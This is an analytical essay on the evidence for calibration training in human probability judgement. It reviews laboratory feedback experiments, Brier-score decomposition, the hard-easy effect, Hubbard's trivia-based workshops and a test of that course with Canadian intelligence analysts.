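# Does calibration training work? Evidence from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, Hubbard and the Good Judgment Project

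## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration training is instruction and practice meant to make people's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. Decisions in medicine, engineering and intelligence work often depend on an expert's guess at a probability, so a cheap way to improve such guesses would be useful. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested calibration training in the laboratory in 1980. Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, later built a commercial course on it. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, tried training in randomised experiments on political events.

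A shop manager who writes down the chance that each delivery will arrive on time is calibrated if, over many deliveries, 80% of those marked "80%" arrive on time, 60% of those marked "60%" do, and so on. The manager is overconfident if only 70% of the "80%" deliveries arrive on time, and underconfident if 95% do. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) used this definition in *Calibration of Probabilities*, their review of the early research. It applies over the long run, so one late delivery marked "80%" doesn't show that the manager is miscalibrated. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a manager who knows only that four in five deliveries arrive on time can write "80%" for every delivery and be perfectly calibrated.

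Calibration also differs from consistency, because a person's probabilities can obey every rule of probability theory and still match the world badly. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) asked when a consistent person should expect to be calibrated, and concluded that efforts to train people for it "may be misplaced". I think the practical case for training survives this objection, because a patient who acts on a doctor's 90% needs to know whether such predictions come true 90% or 75% of the time, even if the doctor's beliefs are consistent.

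### Two kinds of question

Most laboratory work uses two-choice questions, such as "Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?" The person picks an answer and states their confidence in it, from 50% (a coin toss) to 100% (certainty). The scale starts at 50% because anyone less confident than that should have picked the other answer. The researcher then groups the answers by confidence and calculates the share that are right in each group. Overall overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of all answers that are right. Too much confidence at 90% can cancel out too little at 60% in this figure, so researchers usually look at each confidence level as well.

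An interval question asks for a quantity, such as the shortest distance from England to Australia. The person answers with a range that they are, for example, 90% sure contains the true value. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten true values will fall outside their 90% ranges. An overconfident person gives ranges that are too narrow, so more of the true values fall outside them.

### Untrained people, and the weather forecasters

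The typical results were well established by the end of the 1970s. People who said they were 90% sure of their answers to two-choice questions were right about 75% of the time, according to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). When they said 70%, they were right about 60% of the time, and when they said they were certain, they were right about 80% of the time. Subjects were confident enough in the answers they called certain to bet money on them.

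People did worse on interval questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In one experiment they describe, T. A. Brown gave 31 people historical data with every question, such as eight years of quarterly figures for the consumer price index. The true value still fell outside their ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest figure in the historical data would have contained the true value.

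Expertise did not help much by itself. Psychology graduate students answered 76% of questions correctly in both psychology and general knowledge, and they were no better calibrated in their own field.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, where sensible reasoning leads to the wrong answer. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 sets of results from hand-picked trivia with 35 from questions that researchers drew at random from a defined field, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. But people got 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points on the hand-picked questions and one point on the random ones.

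Weather forecasters were the known exception. In the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts for 1967–68, the stated probability differed from the observed frequency by an average of only three percentage points for the period just ahead and five points for the most distant period. Forecasters also did well with ranges for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, the actual temperature fell outside their 75% ranges 27% and 21% of the time; the ideal was 25%. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters can make both kinds of forecast reliably. But Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that the participants in a 1971 forecasting study missed about 30% of the time with 98% ranges.

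Practice is the obvious explanation for good calibration. Forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951 overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to years of working with probabilities. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, add expert bridge players and racetrack bettors to the list of well-calibrated groups, and point out that all of them get clear, repeated feedback. This evidence is not experimental, so other explanations are possible. Tomorrow's rain may be easier to judge than a question about absinthe, and people who judge probabilities poorly may not remain bridge experts for long.

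### The Brier score and its parts

Researchers need a measure that a person cannot improve by retreating to safe answers. The usual choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

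= (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here N is the number of forecasts, and k labels each group of forecasts that share the same stated probability. For each group, nₖ is its size, fₖ is the stated probability and oₖ is the share of its events that happened, while o is the share of all events that happened. The calibration part is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in each group, weighted by group size, and zero is perfect. Resolution is larger when the groups' shares lie further from the overall share, meaning the person better separates events that happen from those that do not. Variability depends only on how common the events are.

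Suppose a person makes 100 forecasts. Fifty are at 0.9, and 35 of those events happen. The other fifty are at 0.3, and 15 happen. Half of all the events happen, so variability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The forecasts at 0.3 match the observed rate, while those at 0.9 are 0.2 above the observed rate of 0.7. The calibration part is the average of the squared gaps, (0 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.02. The observed rate in each group is 0.2 from the overall rate of 0.5, so resolution is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23.

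| What the person says | Calibration | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Saying 0.7 instead of 0.9 removes the calibration error and lowers the score to 0.21. Resolution doesn't change, because the person still sorts the events into the same two groups and has only put a better number on one of them. Saying 0.5 every time also gives perfect calibration, but it doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones and produces the worst score in the table. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw a real danger that trainees could learn to recite the overall rate in this way.

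In the uncoached part of their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues collected 680 answers to two-choice questions from 68 people, who were 72% confident on average but right only 63% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.246, which is the variability (0.233) plus the calibration part (0.022) minus the resolution (0.009). This is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by guessing at random and saying 50% every time.

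Some studies, including those of the Good Judgment Project, use a two-sided version of the score, which adds the squared gap for the event happening to the squared gap for it not happening. With two possible outcomes, this doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and the 0.23 above becomes 0.46. On that scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

### The hard-easy effect

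People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On two-choice questions, the switch comes when people get about 75% right. Confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments and part-experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

Training is hard to judge because its measured effect can depend on how difficult the test questions are. Suppose a course teaches someone to lower every confidence rating by 10 percentage points, but nothing about which answers to trust. On hard questions, where the person used to be 75% confident and 60% right, the error shrinks from 15 points to 5. On easy ones, where the person was 80% confident and 85% right, it grows from 5 points to 15. A researcher would therefore report success after testing with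 hard questions and harm after testing with easy ones. With equal numbers of each, overall overconfidence goes from plus 5 points to minus 5, so the error is the same size as before.

The hand-picked trivia questions raise the same problem. A trainee who learns from them to lower each confidence estimate by nine percentage points will be roughly calibrated on similar questions. On randomly drawn questions, the same habit would leave the trainee eight points underconfident, based on the averages reported by Juslin and colleagues.

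Researchers also dispute how much of the hard-easy effect is psychological. Part of it comes from the scale, since someone who gets every answer right cannot be overconfident, and someone who does no better than chance cannot be underconfident when the lowest permitted answer is 50%. Luck also contributes, because the share of right answers is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. In the random-question data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues at first found that overconfidence fell by about six points for every ten-point rise in the share right. After they corrected for both problems, the fall was two points, and the margin of error included zero. Difficulty does not fully explain overconfidence on trivia questions either. When they compared hard question sets with the same share of right answers, overconfidence was ten points on the hand-picked sets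 and five on the random ones.

In 2009 Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the point about luck into a proof. Write d for the share right on a test and f for average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. The hard-easy effect is then a negative covariance between d and f − d, which works out as

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and is bound to be negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than the share right does. Consider a person whose every stated probability is correct. By luck, this person will get a few more right than expected on one test and a few less on another. The lucky test looks easy and the person looks underconfident on it; the unlucky one looks hard, and there the person looks overconfident. Under realistic assumptions, Merkle found, perfect judges show the effect, and so do people whose confidence has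 nothing to do with the questions.

If the test after a course is easier than the test before it, overconfidence will probably fall whether or not anybody learned anything. Training studies therefore need tests of equal difficulty, or an untrained group that takes the same tests.

### What training has to achieve

A calibration figure can improve because people become less confident or because they become more accurate, as shown by an experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1962 and that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe. Undergraduates looked at personality-test profiles of hospital patients, judged whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons, and stated their confidence. Half then received training in calibration, with their own results and advice after every 50 profiles. Their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, their accuracy stayed at 68%, and the average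 gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.15 to 0.11. The other half learned simple rules for reading the profiles. Their confidence stayed at 78%, their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, and their gap narrowed slightly more, from 0.17 to 0.10, although their training did not cover confidence.

The calibration group seems to have made a confidence shift, lowering its stated confidence in general without getting better at judging which answers were right. Such a shift helps only if the person was overconfident and the reduction matches the overconfidence. For example, someone who is regularly right 75% of the time when they say 90% would do better to say 75%.

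A calibration course has to produce a gain, and it takes many questions to show one convincingly. In early simulations by Phillips and Lichtenstein, a person who said 80% when the true probability was 70%, and 20% when it was 35%, had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test. The gain also has to last after the course ends and trainees stop receiving scores. It has to transfer to subjects and kinds of question they did not practise, which Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected would take separate training on hard and easy tasks. Finally, it has to be more than a shift in confidence, so researchers should look for better resolution, or at least check that trained people have not become underconfident on questions they find easy.

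## The feedback experiments of 1980 and their follow-ups

P. A. Adams and J. K. Adams published the earliest training study, *Training in Confidence Judgments*, in 1958. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, list it among the experiments in which performance feedback improved calibration. In 1961 Adams and Adams wrote about the "feelings of doubt" that people consult before they state their confidence. Koriat and colleagues took up the phrase and described two steps, in which a person first has a feeling of doubt and then translates it into a number. Either step could go wrong, and much of the later work bears on which one training improves.

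### Eleven sessions, then three

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, the trainees saw a graph of their calibration and their Brier score, calibration score and overconfidence, and discussed the results with the experimenter for five to ten minutes. The experimenters never told them the right answer to any question, so the trainees could not improve by learning facts.

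The training worked on questions like those in the sessions. Koriat and colleagues report that, for 12 trainees, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 and the calibration score from 0.015 to 0.005. Almost all the learning came right after the first round of feedback, and the other ten sessions added little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then ran a second experiment with only three sessions and saw the same pattern.

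A calibration score of 0.005 is about as good as a 200-question test can show. Even perfectly calibrated people will miss their stated percentages a little by luck. If they give confidence fₖ on nₖ questions, the average squared miss at that level is fₖ(1 − fₖ)/nₖ. The calibration score weights each level by nₖ, which then cancels, leaving

expected score from luck alone = (1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ)

For someone who uses all six levels from 50% to 100%, the sum is 0.95, so luck contributes about 0.005 on 200 questions. People who use fewer levels have a lower floor, and some real error may have remained, but the floor helps explain why ten more sessions produced little further improvement.

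Better calibration improved the Brier score by only roughly 0.01, on a scale where saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and Stone and Opel note that the training had no effect on resolution. Some subjects also had little to gain, since about a third already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before the training.

Transfer to other tasks was weaker. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. The three-session course had similarly limited transfer.

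### Why one round of feedback might be enough

Koriat and colleagues thought the trainees had probably learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. People can do that as soon as they see their own record, without ten more sessions. On this account, the trainees had erred only in turning their feelings of doubt into numbers.

A better translation should carry over to any task with the same answer scale. But Koriat and colleagues pointed out that the training had failed to carry over to tasks with the same way of answering and different content, and concluded that translation was not the full explanation.

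Their own experiments support this. In the first, the 68 people whose uncoached answers had scored little better than guessing then answered ten more questions, this time after writing down reasons for and against each possible answer. They received no feedback. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8 and the calibration score from 0.022 to 0.005, an improvement about as large as that from training. The share of right answers also rose by four points, perhaps because some people caught their own mistakes.

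In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote down one reason. Those who wrote a reason against their choice improved their calibration score from 0.015 to 0.009. Those who wrote a reason in favour hardly changed (0.020 to 0.018), presumably because people look for supporting reasons anyway. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for contrary reasons because they had written only or mostly supporting ones, so the result describes people who managed the task. Still, part of overconfidence seems to arise while people weigh the evidence, before they choose a probability, and a graph of past results does not obviously help with that part.

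Explanation alone does not seem to help. For *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (1981), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people lengthy instructions on what confidence judgements mean and how the experimenters would score them. The instructions made no difference to performance, according to *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on the research contract that funded the work. According to the report's review of earlier studies, simply warning people about overconfidence also failed, but intensive training with personal feedback worked.

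### The test months later

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (August 1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported a follow-up study of their trainees. Of the 24 people they had trained across the two experiments, 16 agreed to come back. Six had taken the 11-session course a year earlier, and ten had taken the three-session course three to six months earlier. The researchers compared them with 13 untrained people who had answered a job listing, and with eight people who had done or assisted with research on probability judgement, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. They dropped one trained and one untrained person who seem to have misread some of the instructions.

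Each participant answered 500 questions about which of two places has more people, which of two cities is farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first.

| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Researchers (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration score | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
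| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity ratio (explained below) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had a significantly better calibration score than either of the other groups. They claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group, and were usually right when they did. Taken at face value, this is good evidence that the effects of training last, since the trained group had received no feedback for at least three months.

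The differences between the groups may not be due to training alone, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not assign people to them at random. A third of the trainees did not come back, and those who did may have been keener. The experimenters also asked the trained people and the researchers to be as well calibrated as possible, but did not ask this of the untrained people, who knew nothing about calibration. Some of the difference could therefore come from how hard people tried during the test.

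The trained group's score of 0.0055 was also a little worse than a comparison with the 0.005 from the end of training suggests. Luck contributes only about 0.002 on 500 questions, so most of the score was real error. The training may have faded somewhat, or may not have carried over fully to a test made up entirely of populations, distances and dates.

### Did the trained group learn to tell hard from easy?

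The hard-easy effect gave Lichtenstein and Fischhoff a deeper worry about their own result. To study the effect, they needed a measure of difficulty that did not depend on people's scores on the test. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, so they used the ratio of the larger to the smaller. They put the 250 questions with the largest ratios in the easy half and the rest in the hard half. The split worked well, with people getting 81% of the easy half right and 58% of the hard half.

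They then calculated how far each person's confidence followed the change in difficulty. With f for average confidence and d for the share of answers right,

sensitivity ratio = (f on easy − f on hard) / (d on easy − d on hard)

A ratio of 1 means that confidence rises as much as accuracy does, and a ratio of 0 means that confidence doesn't change. The average was 0.37 for the untrained group and 0.30 for the trained group, which was not a statistically significant difference, so training had not made people any better at adjusting their confidence to difficulty. If accuracy rises by 24 points from the hard half to the easy half, a person with a ratio of 0.30 becomes only about seven points more confident.

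A ratio of 1 is very hard to achieve, because people who do not know the populations of Helsinki and Milan cannot know how close they are. Even a perfectly calibrated person would probably be somewhat overconfident on the hard half of the questions and underconfident on the easy half. But all three groups answered the same questions, so this does not explain why the trained group did no better than the untrained one.

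Low sensitivity makes the main result hard to interpret. A group whose confidence barely changes with difficulty will be well calibrated at one level of difficulty and badly calibrated on easier or harder tests. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the untrained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 78% right, and the trained group on one where they got 63% right. The trained group got 67% right in the follow-up, the same as in the last round of training. The researchers conceded that the trained group might have looked better calibrated only because the difficulty of the test happened to suit them.

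Their figures allow a rough calculation of what would have happened on other tests. If overconfidence changes steadily with difficulty, then

overconfidence ≈ (1 − sensitivity ratio) × (best difficulty − d)

This reproduces the overall overconfidence of all three groups to within half a point. On a hard test, with 55% of answers right, it gives overconfidence of about 14 points for untrained people and 6 for trained people. On an easy test, with 85% right, it gives underconfidence of about 4 points for untrained people and 15 for trained people. The two groups are equally far off at about 70% right, and on easier tests the trained group would probably have been further off.

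The follow-up results are at least as consistent with a lasting shift in confidence as with a lasting improvement in judgement. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, describe a plausible mechanism in which people start a task expecting a certain level of difficulty and their answers stay too close to that expectation. If so, the trainees may mainly have learned from the 200 questions and the graph how hard Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's questions were.

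All eight researchers in the third group were underconfident, apparently because they knew the literature on overconfidence and overcorrected for it. They were also more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, with an average ratio of 0.60. Perceptronics' final report says they were no more sensitive than untrained people, but it offers no new data, and the original figures show a clear difference. The source of this sensitivity is unclear. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were above average even in this group, admitted that they did not know how they had done it.

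### Feedback about the record and feedback about the subject

Later experimenters separated the kinds of feedback more carefully. In a 1992 study that Stone and Opel summarise, Benson and Önkal asked people to forecast football games. Feedback on calibration improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not change resolution. A group given feedback on resolution did not improve on any measure. This makes sense, since forecasters who learn they are bad at telling winners from losers still don't know what to look for.

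A 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod found the reverse, with feedback improving resolution but not calibration. Participants had to come up with their own answers, and the analysis left out more than a third of the questions because people had not answered them. Stone and Opel suspect that feedback led people to use more levels of confidence, which can raise a resolution score even when judgement is no better.

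Stone and Opel ran the cleanest test of the difference. They randomly assigned 84 undergraduates who knew little about art history to three groups. Everyone heard a short explanation of calibration, looked at 100 slides of artworks, and stated the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, in which each person saw their own calibration graph and got two to five minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme answers. The second group had a 30-minute lecture on art history and a practice quiz. The third did an unrelated task. All three then judged 100 new slides. Half of the slides in each set were hard and half were easy, based on other students' results.

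| Before → after | Performance feedback | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in points, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence in points, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Resolution, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Resolution, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
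| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Brier score, easy slides | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152 | 0.175 → 0.153 |

Performance feedback cut overconfidence on the hard slides by eight points, compared with two points in the untrained group. On the easy slides, overconfidence also fell more with training than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the trained students ended up slightly underconfident. Their resolution did not improve.

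The other two groups chose 0% and 100% more often than any other answer, and those answers were generally the worst calibrated. The feedback group rarely used them and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. At any given level of confidence, its answers were only slightly better calibrated than those of the other groups, so most of the feedback group's gain came from following the advice to avoid extremes, which is close to a pure confidence shift.

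Feedback also did little for overall accuracy. The feedback group's Brier scores did not improve significantly more than the untrained group's on either set of slides. On the hard slides they finished at 0.259, worse than if they had always said 50%. The lecture helped more. It lowered the score on hard slides to 0.233, because students who know something about Renaissance painting can tell the periods apart.

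But the lecture made overconfidence worse. On the easy slides, the students' accuracy rose seven points and their confidence about twice as much. Stone and Opel think the lecture presented its rules as more reliable than they were, so the students reasonably assumed they had learned a lot. Stone and Opel recommend combining teaching on the subject with performance feedback, although they did not test the combination.

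Outcome feedback has had mixed results. In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people tried five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the right answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. In 1997 Stankov and Crawford found that giving people the answers on a vocabulary test increased their overconfidence, presumably because they felt they were doing well. Seeing the right answers seems to help when it shows people that they are doing worse than they thought. Stone and Opel explain the mixed results in a similar way.

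### Is training for calibration misplaced?

Lichtenstein, who had run the training experiments, raised a more basic objection with Kadane. They found that a consistent person who learns the outcome of each event before judging the next will always expect to be well calibrated. If the person gets no such feedback and has no reason to tell the events apart, they will expect good calibration only if they regard the events as independent.

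Suppose a historian finds a list of 20 dates and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is genuine. If it is genuine, all the dates are right, and if it is a forgery, they are all wrong. The historian should say 70% for each date, but either all 20 will be right or none will. The historian knows in advance that these answers will look badly calibrated, even though they are not a mistake. If the historian then learns whether the first date is right, they can say 100% or 0% for the other 19 and be right every time.

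*Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. This probably applies to most people who sign up for calibration training, since a wrong answer given with 90% confidence is a reason to doubt their next 90% judgment.

The argument shows that a poor calibration score on one set of questions does not prove that someone reasons badly. It is less convincing as a case against training. Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves suspected that the widespread finding of overconfidence was valid, and if shared luck were the only cause, underconfidence should be about as common. Feedback is also central to the argument. The 1980 trainees did not learn the answers one by one, but they did learn how often they had been right at each level of confidence, and a consistent person should use that information.

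Kadane and Fischhoff later developed a version that applies more directly to what the trainees seem to have learned. If a rule for correcting probabilities always changes 80% to 70%, whatever the event, it must also change 20% to 30%, because an event with an 80% chance of happening has a 20% chance of not happening. Five equally likely outcomes, only one of which can occur, each have a 20% chance. The rule would raise each to 30%, for an impossible total of 150%. In the general proof, the corrected probabilities of n equally likely outcomes must still add up to 1, so each must stay at 1/n, and any group of k outcomes must stay at k/n. The only rule that always obeys the laws of probability therefore leaves every probability unchanged.

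The contradiction never comes up when a trainee applies such a rule to trivia, because the questions are unrelated, but it does when a forecaster has to divide 100% among five election candidates. The proof also allows narrower corrections, such as a weather forecaster adjusting for a known tendency to overpredict rain in particular.

Kadane and Fischhoff still recommend prompt and unambiguous feedback, with clear incentives to be candid about uncertainty, so that people give better probabilities in the first place. They warn that corrections carried from one setting to another can make matters worse if the new questions are easier or harder. The failed transfer tasks of 1980 and the trained group's low sensitivity to difficulty are both consistent with that warning. "Misplaced" seems fair for someone who hopes that an afternoon of trivia questions will correct their confidence about everything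 else, but too strong for someone who will keep answering the same kind of question and seeing their results.

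## Hubbard's half-day course and the tests of trivia practice, 1990s to now

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reviewed the results with their trainees after each session, which would make a company course expensive. Since 1995 Hubbard has taught calibration to managers and analysts, in a workshop that now takes about half a day. Hubbard (2010) describes the method in the second edition of *How to Measure Anything*, a book for managers on measuring things that seem unmeasurable. Hubbard's consulting models use ranges that the client's staff estimate from judgement. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, security experts estimated how many virus attacks would hit the whole department each year. Their 90% range was two to four, and it was used in judging a $130 million spending plan.

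In his book, Hubbard claims that people who train on trivia can then apply the skill to any subject they have to estimate. That is far more than the 1980 experiments support, because training in those experiments transferred inconsistently even to related tasks.

### The exercises

Trainees begin with a trivia test of ten interval questions, such as the year in which Newton published the law of gravitation, and ten true-or-false statements, such as "Napoleon was born on the island of Corsica." They give a 90% range for each question and a confidence from 50% to 100% for each statement. They then see the answers and compare the number they got right with the number they expected. The expected number is nine for the ranges and ten times their average confidence for the statements, so someone who was 79% confident on average expected to get about eight statements right.

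Most people's ranges are far too narrow. Hubbard attributes this partly to anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it. People think of a best guess and add a little on each side. Trainees learn to start with an absurdly wide range and cut away values they know are ridiculous. One trainee gave what they called a pure guess of 100 to 120 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 747. After Hubbard asked whether it could be 20 feet, less than 50, or longer than a football field, the trainee settled on 50 to 250 feet. The tests that accompany Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* give the answer as 196 feet. Trainees also check each end of a range separately. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance on either side, so they should be 95% sure the true value is below the top and 95% sure it is above the bottom.

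Hubbard then teaches the equivalent bet. Suppose a trainee claims to be 90% sure that Newton published between 1670 and 1690. The trainee can try to win an imaginary $1,000 by betting that the true year is inside the range or by spinning a dial that pays out 90% of the time. About 80% of people choose the dial, which only makes sense if they think their range has less than a 90% chance of being right. The trainee therefore widens the range, perhaps to 1650–1710, and chooses again. A trainee who now prefers to bet on the range has made it too wide and should narrow it. The range is the right width when the trainee doesn't care which bet they get. With true-or-false statements, the odds on the dial change instead. Someone who claims to be 80% sure of a statement about Napoleon, but would be just as happy with a dial that pays out 70% of the time, should say 70%.

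The bet helps people whose stated number doesn't match their own sense of doubt, which is the translation error that Koriat and colleagues described. It adds no new facts about Newton, so if the sense of doubt is itself wrong, a trainee can play the game honestly and still settle on a bad range.

Another technique has trainees re-examine the evidence. In the book's version, they list two reasons why an estimate could be right and two why it could be wrong. In the online version of the course, as Kelly and Mandel (2024) describe it in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, they assume their answer is wrong, explain why, and then adjust it. Trainees in the workshop apply the techniques to a new test, see the answers, and repeat this for up to five tests.

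### Hubbard's results

Trainees start out very overconfident. On the first ten interval questions, 56% of them get five or fewer true values inside their 90% ranges. A calibrated person would do that badly about once in 612 tests. On the true-or-false statements, trainees expect to get 74% right but get 62%.

By 2009 Hubbard had records for more than 200 trainees and counted 75% of them as ideally calibrated by the fifth test. Another 10% had improved significantly but were not ideally calibrated, and 15% had not improved. In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'*, Hubbard (2014) reported more than 900 trainees and said that about 80% become nearly perfectly calibrated.

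Academic studies usually report smaller gains, and Hubbard reasonably explains that these studies mostly publish averages. The average in his own workshops levelled off below 90% after two or three tests, which he attributes to a few people who did poorly throughout. The later averages also leave out some of the best performers, because trainees who did well early could skip the remaining tests.

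But it is hard to tell from such short tests which individuals are calibrated. Suppose that someone's 90% ranges really contain the true value only 60% of the time. The chance that this person gets eight or more out of ten is

45(0.6)⁸(0.4)² + 10(0.6)⁹(0.4) + (0.6)¹⁰ = 0.121 + 0.040 + 0.006 ≈ 0.17

About one in six such people would therefore look roughly calibrated. After the first round, Hubbard uses 20-question tests, which are better, but many moderately overconfident people still pass them.

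| How often the person's 90% ranges contain the true value | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 | Chance of 16 or more out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Repeated testing makes this worse because Hubbard still counts people who reach calibration on an early test in his later totals. If the pass mark were 80%, a person at the 60% level who learned nothing would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least one of the five tests. For a person at the 70% level, the chance would be nearly four in five.

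In the answers to his *How to Measure Anything Workbook* (2014), Hubbard explains that about as many people look calibrated on a ten-question test as would by luck in an uncalibrated group. The 75% figure is supposed to allow for luck, but the book gives neither the pass mark nor the calculation, so readers cannot check it. The workshop tests all take place within the same half-day, so they provide no evidence about whether any improvement lasts.

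Other teachers have had mixed results. Dale Roenigk of the University of North Carolina gave the training to students, who improved significantly, but a much smaller share of them became calibrated than of Hubbard's own trainees. Hubbard suggests that the students had less reason to care, and that other instructors who got weaker results had left out some of the techniques, particularly the equivalent bet. Either explanation could be right, but Hubbard does not report the experiment needed to test them, in which some trainees would get the bet and others only the feedback.

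### Trained analysts and untrained executives

Hubbard's main evidence that trivia practice works for real forecasts is a comparison from 1997. Giga Information Group, which sold research on the computer industry, had started giving its clients odds on future events and wanted to know whether the odds were any good. Hubbard trained 16 of its analysts. In January they judged 20 predictions about the industry, such as whether Intel would release its 300 MHz Pentium by 1 June. Sixteen chief information officers from client organisations judged the same predictions without the training.

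The analysts were close to perfectly calibrated. They were a little underconfident at the bottom of the scale, where they were right about 65% of the time when they said 50%, and a little overconfident at the top. The executives were far more overconfident. Of the 58 predictions they made with 90% confidence, fewer than 60% were right, and of the 21 they made with 100% confidence, only 67% were right. The analysts were more careful about when to claim high confidence, but they didn't get more predictions right than the executives.

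Hubbard concluded that the difference was due entirely to the training. The comparison can't establish that, because nobody assigned people to the two groups at random. The analysts studied the industry for a living, and their employer had already committed to publishing odds, so they may have been better calibrated than their clients on this sort of question even before the training. He tested them beforehand and found them as overconfident as the executives later were, but that test used trivia, which tends to produce more overconfidence than other questions. All 32 people also judged the same 20 events, so one surprise could make many confident answers wrong at once, and a few hundred such answers carry much less information than the same number of independent ones.

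The comparison does show that people who have practised on trivia can later make well-calibrated forecasts about their own industry several months ahead. To find out whether the practice was the reason, Hubbard could have trained a randomly chosen half of the analysts and given all the analysts the 20 predictions.

### A test by outside researchers

Kelly and Mandel, who worked at Canada's defence research agency, tested the online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course typically takes three to four hours, and trainees answer 100 questions of each kind over six tests. They see the right answers (outcome feedback) and summaries of their own record (performance feedback).

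About a week before the course, the analysts answered 20 two-choice questions and 20 interval questions on the populations of large urban areas. They answered another 40 an average of 2.2 days after it, with a median of one day. The researchers had matched the two sets using an earlier experiment, in which people got 69% of the two-choice questions right in both sets and were equally familiar with the places in the two sets of interval questions.

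On the interval questions, the analysts started out very overconfident and improved a great deal. The average improvement was 1.05 times the standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 1.05). The averages that Kelly and Mandel report imply that the ranges contained roughly 40% of the true values before the course and a little over 70% after it, which is still short of 90%. On the second test, 20 of the 70 analysts got either none or all of their 20 ranges right. Only eight or nine would have done so if everyone had been calibrated. These results are far from four in five people being nearly perfect, although populations may be harder to estimate than the quantities in Hubbard's trivia.

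On the two-choice questions, by contrast, the analysts were underconfident before the course and significantly more so after it (d = 0.37). They got 80% right before the course and 76% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Since their underconfidence grew even though their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points.
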